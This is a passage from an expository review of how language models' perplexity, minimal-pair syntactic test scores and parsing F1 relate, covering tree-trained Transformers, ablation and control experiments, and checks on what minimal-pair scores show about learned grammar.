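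The perplexity gap between the model trained on original English and the one trained on Swedish translations also depended on the test text. At 100 megabytes, it was 9.2 points on web text but only 2.6 on news articles. The web test came from the same collection as the original English training text, so it probably favoured that model. Reporting only the web figure would have exaggerated how much training on translations raises perplexity.

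### Syntax and loss during training

Training lowers a model's loss, which for a left-to-right model is the average surprisal of the training text. Researchers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test whether syntactic scores rise as the loss falls.

The third BabyLM competition required checkpoints after every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that, counting repeated passes over the same text. Charpentier and colleagues found that BLiMP accuracy rose for all the models with the number of words they had trained on. But on forming the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed", the models made no progress for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve. In the 100-million-word category, the ability to track objects as they move between boxes started high, fell and rose again.

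The steady rise in BLiMP scores is weak evidence that syntax and loss improve together, because loss falls throughout training and will correlate with almost anything else that improves over the same period. A better test compares checkpoints of different models that have reached the same loss on the same held-out text. If their syntactic scores also agree, loss predicts syntactic performance, and if they differ, something else matters. The main BabyLM results do not include this comparison.

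Kunz's models allow a rough version of this, with separately trained models in place of checkpoints. Increasing the training text from 100 megabytes to a gigabyte lowered average surprisal on web text by about 0.9 bits per token for all five sources in the table that have both figures. The gain on BLiMP ranged from 3.7 points for Javanese to 8.3 for Estonian and original English. Syntax therefore improved as loss fell for all five, but by very different amounts for nearly the same drop in loss.

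Loss can also fail to show when a model learns a rule. In the invented example of verbs after attractors, getting every hard verb wrong added only 0.002 bits per word, so a model could start getting them right between two checkpoints with no visible change in its loss curve. Detecting such changes requires running the minimal pairs at every checkpoint and recording the results for each phenomenon.

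### How both measures relate to human reading times

People read predictable words faster, so reading times offer an outside check on both measures. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues used four of the designs from the 2020 study (the LSTM, RNNG, GPT-2 and 5-gram models). Their data came from one collection of eye movements and two experiments in which people pressed a key to see each new word. For each language model, they first predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then added the model's surprisals and measured how much the prediction improved on held-out words:

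$$\Delta\mathrm{LogLik} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log p(t_i \mid \text{length, frequency, surprisal}) - \log p(t_i \mid \text{length, frequency})\big]$$

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is the average time readers spent on word *i*. The formula leaves out the preceding words, which the full calculation includes because a difficult word can slow readers down on the words after it. A higher value means the model's surprisals match human reading times better.

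Models with lower perplexity generally matched reading times better. The effect was significant within three of the four vocabularies and nearly significant in the largest (p = 0.07). The SG score was not significantly related to reading-time fit once the researchers removed from both the part that perplexity could predict. The 5-gram models were at chance on the syntactic tests and had about twice the perplexity of the neural models, but when trained on the two smaller sets they matched the eye movements better on average than the neural models did.

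One explanation is that ordinary text rarely depends on the constructions in the SyntaxGym suites, so a model can predict reading times from word associations alone. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the collections, Natural Stories, deliberately includes rare constructions. The researchers suggest that everyday reading and responses to carefully built test sentences may require different modelling approaches.

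Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, found the same link with perplexity in newer small Transformers. They trained models with two or four layers on 10 million, 100 million and 2 billion tokens, using three seeds for each, and tested them on six collections of reading times. The correlation between perplexity and fit to reading times was −0.92. They also limited the models' memory of earlier words to resemble human memory, hoping to improve the fit, but none of the limits did so significantly.

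Some of their models started training with a strict limit that was gradually relaxed. In one type, the limit depended on the intervening words. From the fourth of ten passes onward, these models had higher BLiMP accuracy than any model with a fixed limit or none, but they fit reading times worse than the same design with a fixed limit. Bu and colleagues recorded the fixed-limit models' BLiMP scores only at the end of training, so some of those models may have done better earlier. Doubling the training to 20 passes left both kinds of score about the same, which makes it less likely that the models needed more training.

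The BabyLM checkpoints complicate the link between perplexity and fit to human reading times. Fit showed no strong relationship with the number of words the models had seen, although the models presumably got better at predicting text throughout training. Charpentier and colleagues used a different measure, correlating surprisal directly with reading time, and many of their models did not work in the ordinary left-to-right way. The link is also best established for small models. The neural models in the 2020 comparison mostly had perplexities between 30 and 100, and a model with a much lower perplexity may not match human readers any better.

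## Comparing all three measures in models trained on parse trees

The bracketing F1 of a language model trained only on text depends on how researchers extract its trees. A syntactic language model avoids this problem by generating each sentence together with its parse tree, so researchers can measure perplexity, minimal-pair accuracy and F1 on the same model. Most such models, including the recurrent grammar in Hu, Gauthier and colleagues' 2020 study, learn from text that a parser has annotated, whereas PRPN and URNNG learn to build trees from unannotated text.

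### Writing a tree as a sequence

A Transformer predicts one token after another, so researchers first have to turn the tree into a sequence. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, write "the blue bird sings" like this:

(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)

The labels stand for sentence, noun phrase and verb phrase. Each opening or closing bracket, with its label, is one token, so the sequence has ten tokens, of which four are words. The model learns to predict all ten from left to right. The probability of the sentence *x* together with the tree *y* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub>:

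$$P(x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_{t-1})$$

The brackets can make the words easier to predict. After "(VP", for example, the next word is probably a verb.

The simplest design trains an ordinary Transformer on these sequences. Sartran and colleagues' Transformer Grammar also restricts attention. When a constituent closes, the model combines its parts into a single vector, and later predictions can use that vector but not the words inside the constituent. To predict "sings", the model can use "(S", the vector for "the blue bird" and "(VP", but not "bird". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", both the plural "keys" and the singular "cabinet" can influence the verb only through the vector for the whole subject.

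### Perplexity as a sum over trees

Perplexity depends on the probability of the words alone, which is the sum of *P*(*x*, *y*) over every tree the sentence could have. There are infinitely many labelled trees, since a constituent can contain another that covers the same words, and so on without limit. Researchers therefore add up the probabilities for a limited set of proposal trees, which are candidate parses from a separate parser. Sartran and colleagues used 300 per sentence:

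$$P(x) = \sum_{\text{all } y} P(x, y) \;\geq\; \sum_{\text{300 proposals}} P(x, y)$$

Every term is positive, so leaving trees out can only lower the total. The result is a lower bound on the probability and therefore an upper bound on the perplexity.

"I saw the man with the telescope" has two sensible trees, depending on who has the telescope. Suppose a model gives the sentence a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² with one tree, 3 × 10⁻¹² with the other, and 0.2 × 10⁻¹² with all the remaining trees together. Counting only the two sensible trees raises the perplexity over the seven words by 0.4 per cent, and counting only the first raises it by about 7 per cent. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-2 trained on bracketed text had a perplexity of 20.99 with one tree per sentence and 19.97 with 300.

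If a tree-trained model's upper bound on perplexity is below a plain model's exact perplexity, the tree-trained model must be the better predictor. If the bound is above it, the plain model may be better, or the proposals may have missed too many trees. When both models have only upper bounds, a small difference between the bounds may not show which model has the lower perplexity.

Minimal-pair tests that measure surprisal at a critical region need the probability of an unfinished sentence, so researchers have to add up the probabilities of partial trees. They usually find these trees with a beam search, which extends many partial sequences at once and keeps only the most probable. Fried, Stern and Klein (2017) found in *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects* that the standard version fails for these models. An opening bracket is almost always more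 probable than any particular next word, so the search fills up with sequences that keep opening constituents. When the search kept 100 sequences, the resulting trees had an F1 of 29.1 for one model and 27.4 for another. When it compared only partial trees that had reached the same word, the scores rose to 89.6 and 92.2. The surprisal of the critical region is the difference between the logarithms of two sums of tree probabilities. Each sum may fall short by a different amount, so the surprisal can be too high or too low.

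### One hundred copies of each model

Sartran and colleagues trained three models on about 40 million words of newspaper text: a Transformer Grammar, a Transformer-XL trained on the same bracketed sequences with ordinary attention, and a Transformer-XL trained on the words alone. Each model had 252 million parameters, and they trained each one from 100 random seeds. The F1 scores come from smaller versions trained on the Penn Treebank.

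| Measure | Transformer Grammar | Transformer-XL, trees | Transformer-XL, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, single sentences | 30.3 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| Perplexity, whole documents | 26.3 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| SG score | 82.5 | 80.2 | 69.5 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 93.6 | none |

On single sentences, training on trees improved both perplexity and the SG score. The words-only perplexity is exact and the other two are upper bounds, so the tree-trained models' perplexity advantage is at least as large as measured. The measured advantage is only 0.04 to 0.07 bits per word, while the SG scores differ by 11 to 13 points.

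Of the two tree-trained models, the Transformer Grammar had the higher SG score but the worse perplexity. On whole documents, its perplexity was even worse than the words-only model's. Most of its advantage on the syntactic tests came from licensing, as in pairs with "herself", where the two words that must match are close in the tree but may be far apart in the sentence.

Sartran and colleagues looked for the source of the perplexity gap by comparing the log probabilities that the two tree-trained models gave to each word. The Transformer Grammar's log probabilities were lower by 0.05 on average for frequent words and by 0.55 for rare ones. They were lower by 0.29 for words that had appeared in an earlier sentence but not in the current one, and by 0.13 for words that had not appeared at all. A plausible reason is that a model is less able to repeat a name once the phrase containing it has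 become a single vector. Predicting repeated words well lowers perplexity in ordinary documents but does not help in the SyntaxGym tests. Word frequency explains only about 4 per cent of the variation between the two models' predictions, and repetition about 1 per cent, so they account for the direction of the gap better than for differences on individual words.

The 100 copies also show that comparing single training runs can be misleading. The SG scores of both tree-trained models had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen copy of the Transformer Grammar would beat a randomly chosen copy of the other model only about 85 per cent of the time, even though the difference between their averages is statistically significant.

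The Transformer Grammar also scored higher than GPT-2 (78.4) and two much larger DeepMind models, Gopher (79.5, with 280 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (79.7, with 70 billion). Those results date from 2022, and much smaller plain models have since done better.

### Why the F1 scores are almost equal

The F1 scores of 93.7 and 93.6 come from parse reranking. A separate parser proposed 300 trees for each sentence of the Penn Treebank's test section, and each language model chose the one it gave the highest probability. Sartran and colleagues then scored the chosen trees with EVALB. Because every candidate came from a strong parser, even a poor choice was usually close to the linguists' tree.

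Fried and colleagues had measured this effect on two earlier generative models, using the treebank's development section. The parser that supplied the candidate parses had an F1 of 92.2 by itself, and always choosing the best of its candidates for each sentence would have given 98.2.

| Model | F1 when choosing from the parser's candidates | F1 when searching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network grammar | 93.45 | 89.55 |
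| LSTM trained on bracketed text | 93.66 | 92.20 |

Choosing from the parser's list reduced a gap of 2.7 points to 0.2, but the list also hid some of the recurrent grammar's mistakes. When Fried and colleagues added the grammar's own highest-scoring trees to the parser's candidates, the grammar's F1 fell from 93.45 to 92.78, because it sometimes gave a higher score to a worse tree that the parser had not proposed. Reranking therefore measures how well a model chooses among good parses, and is weak evidence of how well it would parse on its own.

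Sartran and colleagues found the same when they trained a Transformer Grammar on trees in which the parts of every constituent came in reverse order while the words stayed in place. The model's reranking F1 was still 82.0, but its SG score fell to 53.9.

### Training on the wrong trees

The experiment with reversed trees was part of an ablation, a test that removes or changes one ingredient to see what it contributes. The question was whether the tree-trained models benefited from correct syntax or merely from having brackets. Sartran and colleagues also replaced the parser's trees with left-branching and right-branching ones. In the right-branching version, "the blue bird sings" becomes

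(S the (NP blue (VP bird sings VP) NP) S)

The perplexities below are for single sentences of the validation set, so they differ slightly from the test figures above.

| Training trees | Transformer Grammar, perplexity | Transformer Grammar, SG | Transformer-XL, perplexity | Transformer-XL, SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the parser | 31.5 | 82.5 | 30.9 | 80.2 |
| Right-branching | 34.2 | 52.1 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
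| Left-branching | 45.4 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 64.3 |
| Reversed | 49.3 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| None (words only) | – | – | 32.2 | 69.5 |

Right-branching trees raised the Transformer Grammar's perplexity from 31.5 to 34.2, or about 0.12 bits per word, but cut its SG score by 30 points. This is one of the clearest examples of the two measures diverging, since the design, the words and the number of training runs were the same. Of the three kinds of wrong tree, the right-branching ones raised perplexity the least and lowered the SG score the most.

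Right-branching trees probably do little harm to perplexity because their brackets are easy to predict, with the closing ones all at the end. It is less clear why the SG score falls so far below that of a model with no trees. Sartran and colleagues suggest that the Transformer-XL uses some of its capacity to learn where the brackets go, but that would explain a small loss on every measure better than a 16-point loss on one.

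Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a GPT-2 design and found the same pattern. Right-branching trees raised perplexity from 19.97 to 21.22 and lowered the SG score from 73.1 to 42.5, below the plain model's 64.1. The benefit of trees in these studies therefore depends on the trees being roughly correct.

### Other comparisons up to 2026

Tree-trained Transformers often do better on syntactic tests than plain models with similar perplexity. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2-sized models on newspaper text, using the same word pieces for all of them. The plain and tree-trained models had very similar perplexities, but on the larger training set their SG scores were 66.5 for the plain model, 72.3 for one trained on brackets, and 74.8 for one in which part of the attention also followed the tree. On a tenth of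 the BLiMP pairs, the scores were 70.8, 75.1 and 75.3. The researchers calculated the tree-trained models' perplexities from one tree per sentence, so the true figures may be lower. Having the model predict the brackets as a side task, instead of including them in the sequence, improved the syntactic scores only slightly.

Yoshida and Oseki (2022), in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, compared designs with about 16.6 million parameters each, training each with three seeds. SG scores ranged from 48.1 for a plain Transformer to 83.8 for their own design, which merges each finished phrase into one vector and applies attention to the results. Training on trees generally improved perplexity as well. Among the tree-trained models, the Transformers that did not merge phrases had better perplexities but lower SG scores than the two designs that did.

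Yoshida and Oseki also report F1 on some of the test sentences, using a strong parser's trees as the reference. On the centre-embedding tests, the recurrent grammar had a slightly higher F1 than an LSTM trained on the same brackets (96.7 against 96.1) but passed nearly 5 per cent fewer items. A typical pair is "The shirt that the man bought ripped" and "\*The shirt that the man ripped bought". Both sentences have the same tree, so choosing between them depends on the fact that shirts can rip but cannot buy things. A model can bracket the sentence correctly and still fail the pair if its vector for "the shirt that the man bought" does not encode that a shirt is inanimate.

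Perplexity and SG score agreed in Sartran and colleagues' tests on single sentences, but not in Zhao and colleagues' tests of 16 designs that merge phrases. On whole documents, the plain GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.31, and the upper bounds for the tree-trained models ranged from 18.11 to 27.21. Yet 12 of the 16 designs had SG scores 9 to 18 points higher than the plain model's. The other four, which used a small separate network to merge constituents with varying numbers of parts, scored well below the plain model, between 40.8 and 51.9. The network apparently could not merge such constituents well. The design with the best SG score (82.4) had a perplexity of 24.15, so a researcher choosing by perplexity would have rejected it.

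Different minimal-pair tests can disagree too. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a Transformer Grammar with a higher SG score than a plain Transformer-XL (79.6 against 72.1), but the plain model has the higher BLiMP score (75.1 against 73.5). The BLiMP figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a tenth of the pairs and the second from all of them. The paper's own model adjusts attention using a graph of the links between words, which it builds as it goes along, and adds no brackets to the text. The best version had an SG score of 79.7 and almost the same perplexity as the plain model (14.9 against 14.8). Since the graph component adds parameters, the researchers also trained a plain model with 334 million parameters instead of 252 million. Its SG score was 71.8, so size alone did not explain the gain.

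### Brackets, pauses and shuffled brackets

Brackets also lengthen the sequence. A model that processes ten tokens for every four words does more computation per word than a plain model, and this could improve its predictions even if the brackets contained no useful information. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this possibility on the largest scale so far, comparing one plain configuration with 11 that used brackets. The 11 differed in bracket format (for example, no opening brackets, or each closing bracket written two or three times) and in which earlier tokens attention could reach.

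One of the 11 was a control that kept the words in order but put the same brackets in random places. Two other controls used pause tokens, which are learned filler tokens with no content. One adds a pause token after each token of text, doubling the sequence length, and the other adds two, tripling it. Real brackets make the sequence about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times when every closing bracket appears twice, as in a Transformer Grammar. The pause-token controls therefore match the amount of computation only roughly.

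These are some of the results for models with 100 million parameters. Perplexity is for whole documents from BBC News.

| Model | Perplexity | SG | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Real brackets, ordinary attention | 14.7 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Transformer Grammar | 16.4 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Shuffled brackets | 17.9 | 76.6 | 67.8 |
| One pause token | 14.9 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Two pause tokens | 15.1 | 77.0 | 72.6 |

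The Transformer Grammar again had worse perplexity than the plain model but much better syntactic scores, including a lead of 12.5 points on BLiMP. Using real brackets with ordinary attention improved all three figures. The researchers computed perplexity for the tree-trained models from up to 300 proposal trees per sentence, but kept only the most probable tree for each earlier sentence in a document. They note that the result is a bound given those earlier trees, but not for the document as a whole.

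The controls affected the two syntactic tests differently. Pause tokens raised the SG score by 5 to 7 points and shuffled brackets raised it by nearly 7, compared with almost 12 for real brackets, so about half of the gain on SyntaxGym appeared without any syntax in the input. On BLiMP, pause tokens added less than two points, while real brackets added ten. Most of the tree-trained designs beat the controls on the SG score, but one that mixed two types of restricted attention scored 75.8, below two of the three controls.

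Wang and colleagues tested the shuffled-bracket model on plain text, although it had been trained on text full of brackets. This mismatch may account for part of its poor perplexity and BLiMP score, so the pause tokens are the fairer control.

### From 100 million to 1 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with models of 500 million parameters, and a smaller set with models of 1 billion. They did not test a Transformer Grammar at the largest size.

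| Model | SG, 500M | BLiMP, 500M | SG, 1B | BLiMP, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.9 | 72.3 | 88.0 | 79.7 |
| Real brackets | 83.4 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 81.8 |
| Real brackets, closing ones doubled | 80.7 | 83.7 | 89.0 | 81.0 |
| One pause token | 79.0 | 70.9 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Two pause tokens | 78.2 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 80.4 |

At 1 billion parameters, the best tree-trained model leads the plain one by about two points on each syntactic test, down from more than ten at 100 million. Pause tokens lower the SG score at this size, as they did at 500 million, so the gain they give at the smallest size does not hold generally. On BLiMP, one pause token raises the score by 1.2 points, compared with 2.1 for real brackets.

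The training text changed along with model size, so the results don't show that larger models need trees less. The 100-million-parameter models trained on about 10 billion tokens of BBC articles, with some articles repeated up to 64 times. The 500-million-parameter models trained on a cleaned collection of 0.8 billion tokens without the repeats. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, which the researchers also tokenised differently. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between these settings do not isolate the effect of size.

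An earlier set of 500-million-parameter models shows how much the training text matters. Wang and colleagues trained them on the BBC collection when it still contained repeated text. The model with real brackets scored lower than the plain model on the SG tests (63.1 against 71.1) but higher on BLiMP (76.1 against 64.7), and its perplexity was better. The same design scored 83.4 on the SG tests after training on the cleaned collection, though some training settings had also changed.

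The lead at 1 billion parameters is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues report one trained model per configuration, and Sartran and colleagues' copies of the words-only model had a standard deviation of 2.1 points on the SG score. If billion-parameter models vary as much, a two-point difference between single runs could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues' SG score averages six groups of tests, so a group with few items has a large influence. On agreement, for example, the plain model scored 87.7 and the best tree-trained model 86.0, a difference of one item in 57. The usual score averages over individual suites, so Wang and colleagues' 88.0 is not directly comparable with Sartran and colleagues' 69.5.

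The study reports no perplexities for the 1-billion models and no bracketing F1 for any model, so it cannot extend the comparison of all three measures. The researchers also tested the 1-billion models on 11 tasks, such as answering science questions. Average accuracy was 53.2 per cent for the plain model, 55.9 with doubled closing brackets and 55.8 with two pause tokens, so extra computation helped about as much as syntax on these tasks.

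### The parser behind the scores

Several of these results depend on a supervised parser, which annotates the training text and often supplies the proposal trees for the test sentences. A plain model uses no parser in training or testing.

Proposal trees from an outside parser can't give the tree-trained model an unfair advantage on perplexity, because the model has to assign a probability to every bracket as well as every word, and any missing trees lower the sentence's total probability. They can distort minimal-pair results, which depend only on which of two sentences gets the higher probability. The parser learned from mostly grammatical sentences and may propose worse trees for the ungrammatical sentence of a pair. In an invented example, a model gives the ungrammatical sentence 1.5 times the probability of the grammatical one, so it should fail the pair. If the 300 proposals cover 95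 per cent of the probability of the grammatical sentence but only 40 per cent of the other's, the totals are in the ratio 0.95 to 0.6, and the model passes. The model can also fail a pair it should pass, if the parser misreads the grammatical sentence.

Wang and colleagues used a parser's proposals for BLiMP but the model's own beam search for the SG score. At 500 million parameters, real brackets improved BLiMP by 10.5 points and the SG score by only 2.6, as one would expect if the proposals helped. But at 1 billion parameters, the same procedure gave a lead of only 2.1 points on BLiMP, so the proposals alone probably do not add ten points. Qian and colleagues used the model's own search for BLiMP and still found a gain of more than four points. Scoring the same model on the same pairs by both methods would measure the parser's contribution directly.

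Some models need no outside parser at test time. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a Transformer that adds no brackets to the text. As it predicts each word, it also decides which earlier constituent the word joins, and it tracks how deep each word is in the tree so far. The model's own search supplies the trees to sum over. Its SG score was 5 to 13 points above those of standard Transformers, at a similar perplexity, and in a separate experiment on Wikipedia text it matched their syntactic scores with three to five times less data. This is good evidence that the gains from tree training don't come only from proposal trees.

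Murty and colleagues' model, like Wang and colleagues', learned from automatically parsed text, and parsers of this kind learn from trees that linguists have corrected. A tree-trained model therefore indirectly receives information about English grammar that a plain model would have to work out from the words. Its scores can show that such information helps a model generalise, but not that a model can learn the same rules from text alone. The effect of parsing errors is unknown, since Wang and colleagues did not vary the quality of the trees and tested only English.

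## Deciding what a score shows about learned grammar

People use a minimal-pair score to conclude that a model has learned a rule, that it generalises, that it lacks a rule, or that its grammar is like a person's. Each conclusion needs a different check. The checks below assume that simple word-position rules fail on the pairs, and that researchers measured probabilities instead of asking the model for its judgment.

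### Sentences whose meaning gives no help

A model can often pick the right verb without using syntax to find the subject. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark". Dogs bark, but neighbourhoods and parks don't, so a model can match the verb to "dogs" by meaning alone.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this help. They took treebank sentences in four languages, each with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical features. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed if it gave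 "finds" a higher probability than "find". They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence and tested LSTMs trained on Wikipedia text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
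| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs lost between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences but stayed well above chance, so they did not depend on meaning alone. The English figures are the least reliable because they come from only 41 sentences and two constructions.

Native speakers of Italian did the same task, and their accuracy fell from 94.5 to 88.4 per cent on the nonsense sentences, almost as much as the LSTM's. This is partly because nonsense removes the clues that settle an ambiguous structure. In the Italian for "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the people and the model tended to attach "pedestrian" to "rules" and so chose the wrong ending. A drop on nonsense sentences is therefore weak evidence against a model unless people do clearly better on the same sentences.

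Nonsense sentences remove clues from meaning but keep the word order. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) cites the objection that the LSTMs might have given every verb the number of the first noun. To rule this out, a test also needs pairs like Marvin and Linzen's, in which the first noun is not the subject. Newer models need these checks too. Graichen and colleagues note that Transformers often become less accurate on agreement and binding when the words are rare or invented, and they say it is still an open question when models fall back on surface patterns.

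Gulordava and colleagues also found that perplexity predicted agreement accuracy well. Across 68 LSTMs per language, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. These models shared a design and training text and differed only in size and training settings, which may be why perplexity and accuracy were more closely related here than they are across designs.

### Verbs that the test's author did not choose

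Agreement templates usually contain a handful of verbs, but the agreement rule applies to all verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argued that the usual score mixes up whether a model can conjugate any verb correctly in a given sentence with whether the verbs it would actually produce there are correct.

They proposed a score for each. Let *c* be the beginning of a sentence, 𝓛 a long list of verbs, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ the right and wrong forms of a verb ℓ. The equally weighted score (EW) is the share of verbs for which the right form is more probable. The model-weighted score (MW) is the probability of a right form, given that the model produces some form from the list:

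$$\mathrm{EW}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbb{1}\big[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\big] \qquad\quad \mathrm{MW}(c) = \frac{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell} \big[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\big]}$$

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. The model gets full marks on a test that uses only the verb "be". EW is 0.5, because the model prefers the correct form of "be" but not of "exist". MW is 0.7, because the two correct forms have a total probability of 0.7.

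Newman and colleagues applied both scores to Marvin and Linzen's templates and BLiMP's agreement pairs, using 1,265 verbs for GPT-2-XL. These are some of the results, in per cent.

| Position of the verb | Usual score | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Inside a clause after a verb like "knew" | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| After an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |
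| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91 | 75 | 82 |

In every row, GPT-2 did worse over the long list of verbs than over the few in the template. The contrast is sharpest in clauses after verbs like "knew", where GPT-2 would almost always produce a correct form, but over all the verbs gave the right form the higher probability only 65 per cent of the time. For verbs that a model rated very improbable in the sentence, scores dropped by up to 40 per cent.

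Some of the outputs counted as GPT-2 errors may be grammatical. "The officer experience" looks like a mistake for "The officer experiences", but it could begin "The officer experience is overwhelming", and a left-to-right model cannot rule out that continuation. This ambiguity cannot explain all of the drop in scores on the long list, because BERT, which uses the words on both sides, also scored lower on that list in most constructions.

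A short list of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater … are young", the template's verbs were "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". The most probable verbs there were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and for all four BERT gave the correct form the higher probability.

EW is the better measure of whether a model has learned an agreement rule, because the rule applies however likely the verb is. MW is more useful for judging whether the model will write grammatical text. A high MW with a low EW suggests that the model has learned agreement for verbs to which it assigns high probability but has not fully extended it to other verbs.

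### The same pair after other text

Test pairs are short and stand alone, whereas models train on long passages. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy changed when up to 1,000 tokens of other text were put before both sentences of each pair. The tests used BLiMP and 23 of the 34 SyntaxGym suites, with GPT-2 and five of Meta's OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

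| Text before the pair | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia | Almost none |
| Grammatical sentences from the same test set | Up to 20 points higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences from other test sets | Up to 20 points lower |
| Ungrammatical sentences from the same test set | More than 70 points lower for the largest model |

The first row is reassuring, because the models' preferences held after a long stretch of ordinary text. In the last row, after many sentences with one kind of error, the largest model usually preferred another sentence with that error, so it scored far below chance. The effect grew with the length of the preceding text, and neither shared words nor similar grammatical links between words explained it.

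The model may still have the rule despite the reversal. To continue a pattern of agreement errors, a model has to detect what the earlier sentences have in common, and the largest model was the most affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to acceptability as an abstract property of the text they receive. Because a model's preference can change with the preceding text, researchers should score each sentence in a fresh context, so that earlier pairs don't influence later ones. To claim that a model applies a rule in ordinary use, they also need to test the pairs with unrelated text before them.

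### From one construction to its relatives

Even a model that passes with nonsense words and rare verbs may have learned only one sentence pattern. Wilcox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. In the first, a model has seen sentences of the form "No author that the senators liked has had any success" and applies the pattern to new words. In the second, it has seen only simpler sentences with "no" and "any", and separately sentences with relative clauses, and combines the two. Both kinds require abstract categories such as "noun", but only the second extends to a structure that was absent from training. Nobody had checked which structures were in GPT-2's roughly 8 billion tokens of training text, so its scores mainly support a claim about new words.

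Testing related constructions is a more practical way to find out how general a rule is, and the filler-gap dependency is the best-studied case. Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences like "I remember what the nurse should administer to the patient", in four versions, with "what" or "that" and with or without an object. A missing object should be less surprising after "what" than after "that", and this held in 95.8 per cent of items. An object such as "the new medicine" should be more surprising after "what" than after "that", and this held in every item.

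Islands are harder. An "after" clause is one, so a filler cannot usually belong to a gap inside it:

- \*I know who the nurse admitted the patient after inspecting yesterday.

To test this, researchers compare the surprisal of the word after the gap, here "yesterday", with and without a filler:

$$F = S(\text{yesterday} \mid \text{that}) - S(\text{yesterday} \mid \text{who})$$

In an ordinary clause, *F* should be positive, because "who" makes a gap more likely. In an island it should be about zero, because a filler cannot license a gap there. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that GPT-2 lowered its expectation of a gap in eight of the most-studied islands. But *F* would also be near zero if the model had lost information about the filler in a long sentence, so researchers need to compare each island with an equally complex sentence that allows a gap.

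The parasitic gap is an exception to the island rule and provides a harder test. A gap inside an "after" clause becomes acceptable if the main clause has a gap too:

- I know who the nurse admitted after she inspected yesterday.

Here "who" is the object of both "admitted" and "inspected", so *F* should be positive again. GPT-2 showed no effect of the filler in these sentences. It may have learned not to expect gaps in "after" clauses, a rule that is right for most sentences but simpler than the actual rule in English. If the test had left out this exception, GPT-2's success on islands would have looked like knowledge of the full rule.

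GPT-2's accuracy on reflexive pronouns also varied between closely related sentences. With a singular subject and a plural noun nearby, as in "The author with the senators hurt himself", it was right in 89 per cent of items. With "herself" in place of "himself", it was right in only 21 per cent, even though the rule is the same. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference and suggested a mediocre grasp of the rule.

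Models trained on about as much language as a child hears show the same unevenness. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested four GPT-style models from the BabyLM competition on four filler-gap constructions. The models had partly learned the dependency, and those trained on 100 million tokens did better than those trained on 10 million. But the models often failed to extend the dependency from one construction to another or to respect islands fully. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which LSTMs trained on particular filler-gap constructions showed little sign of generalising to others.

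### When a failure comes from the test

A low score needs as much interpretation as a high one, because a doubtful label, a sentence with an odd message or an unsuitable scoring rule can cause it. Parasitic gaps are a useful example because much theory depends on whether models fail on them.

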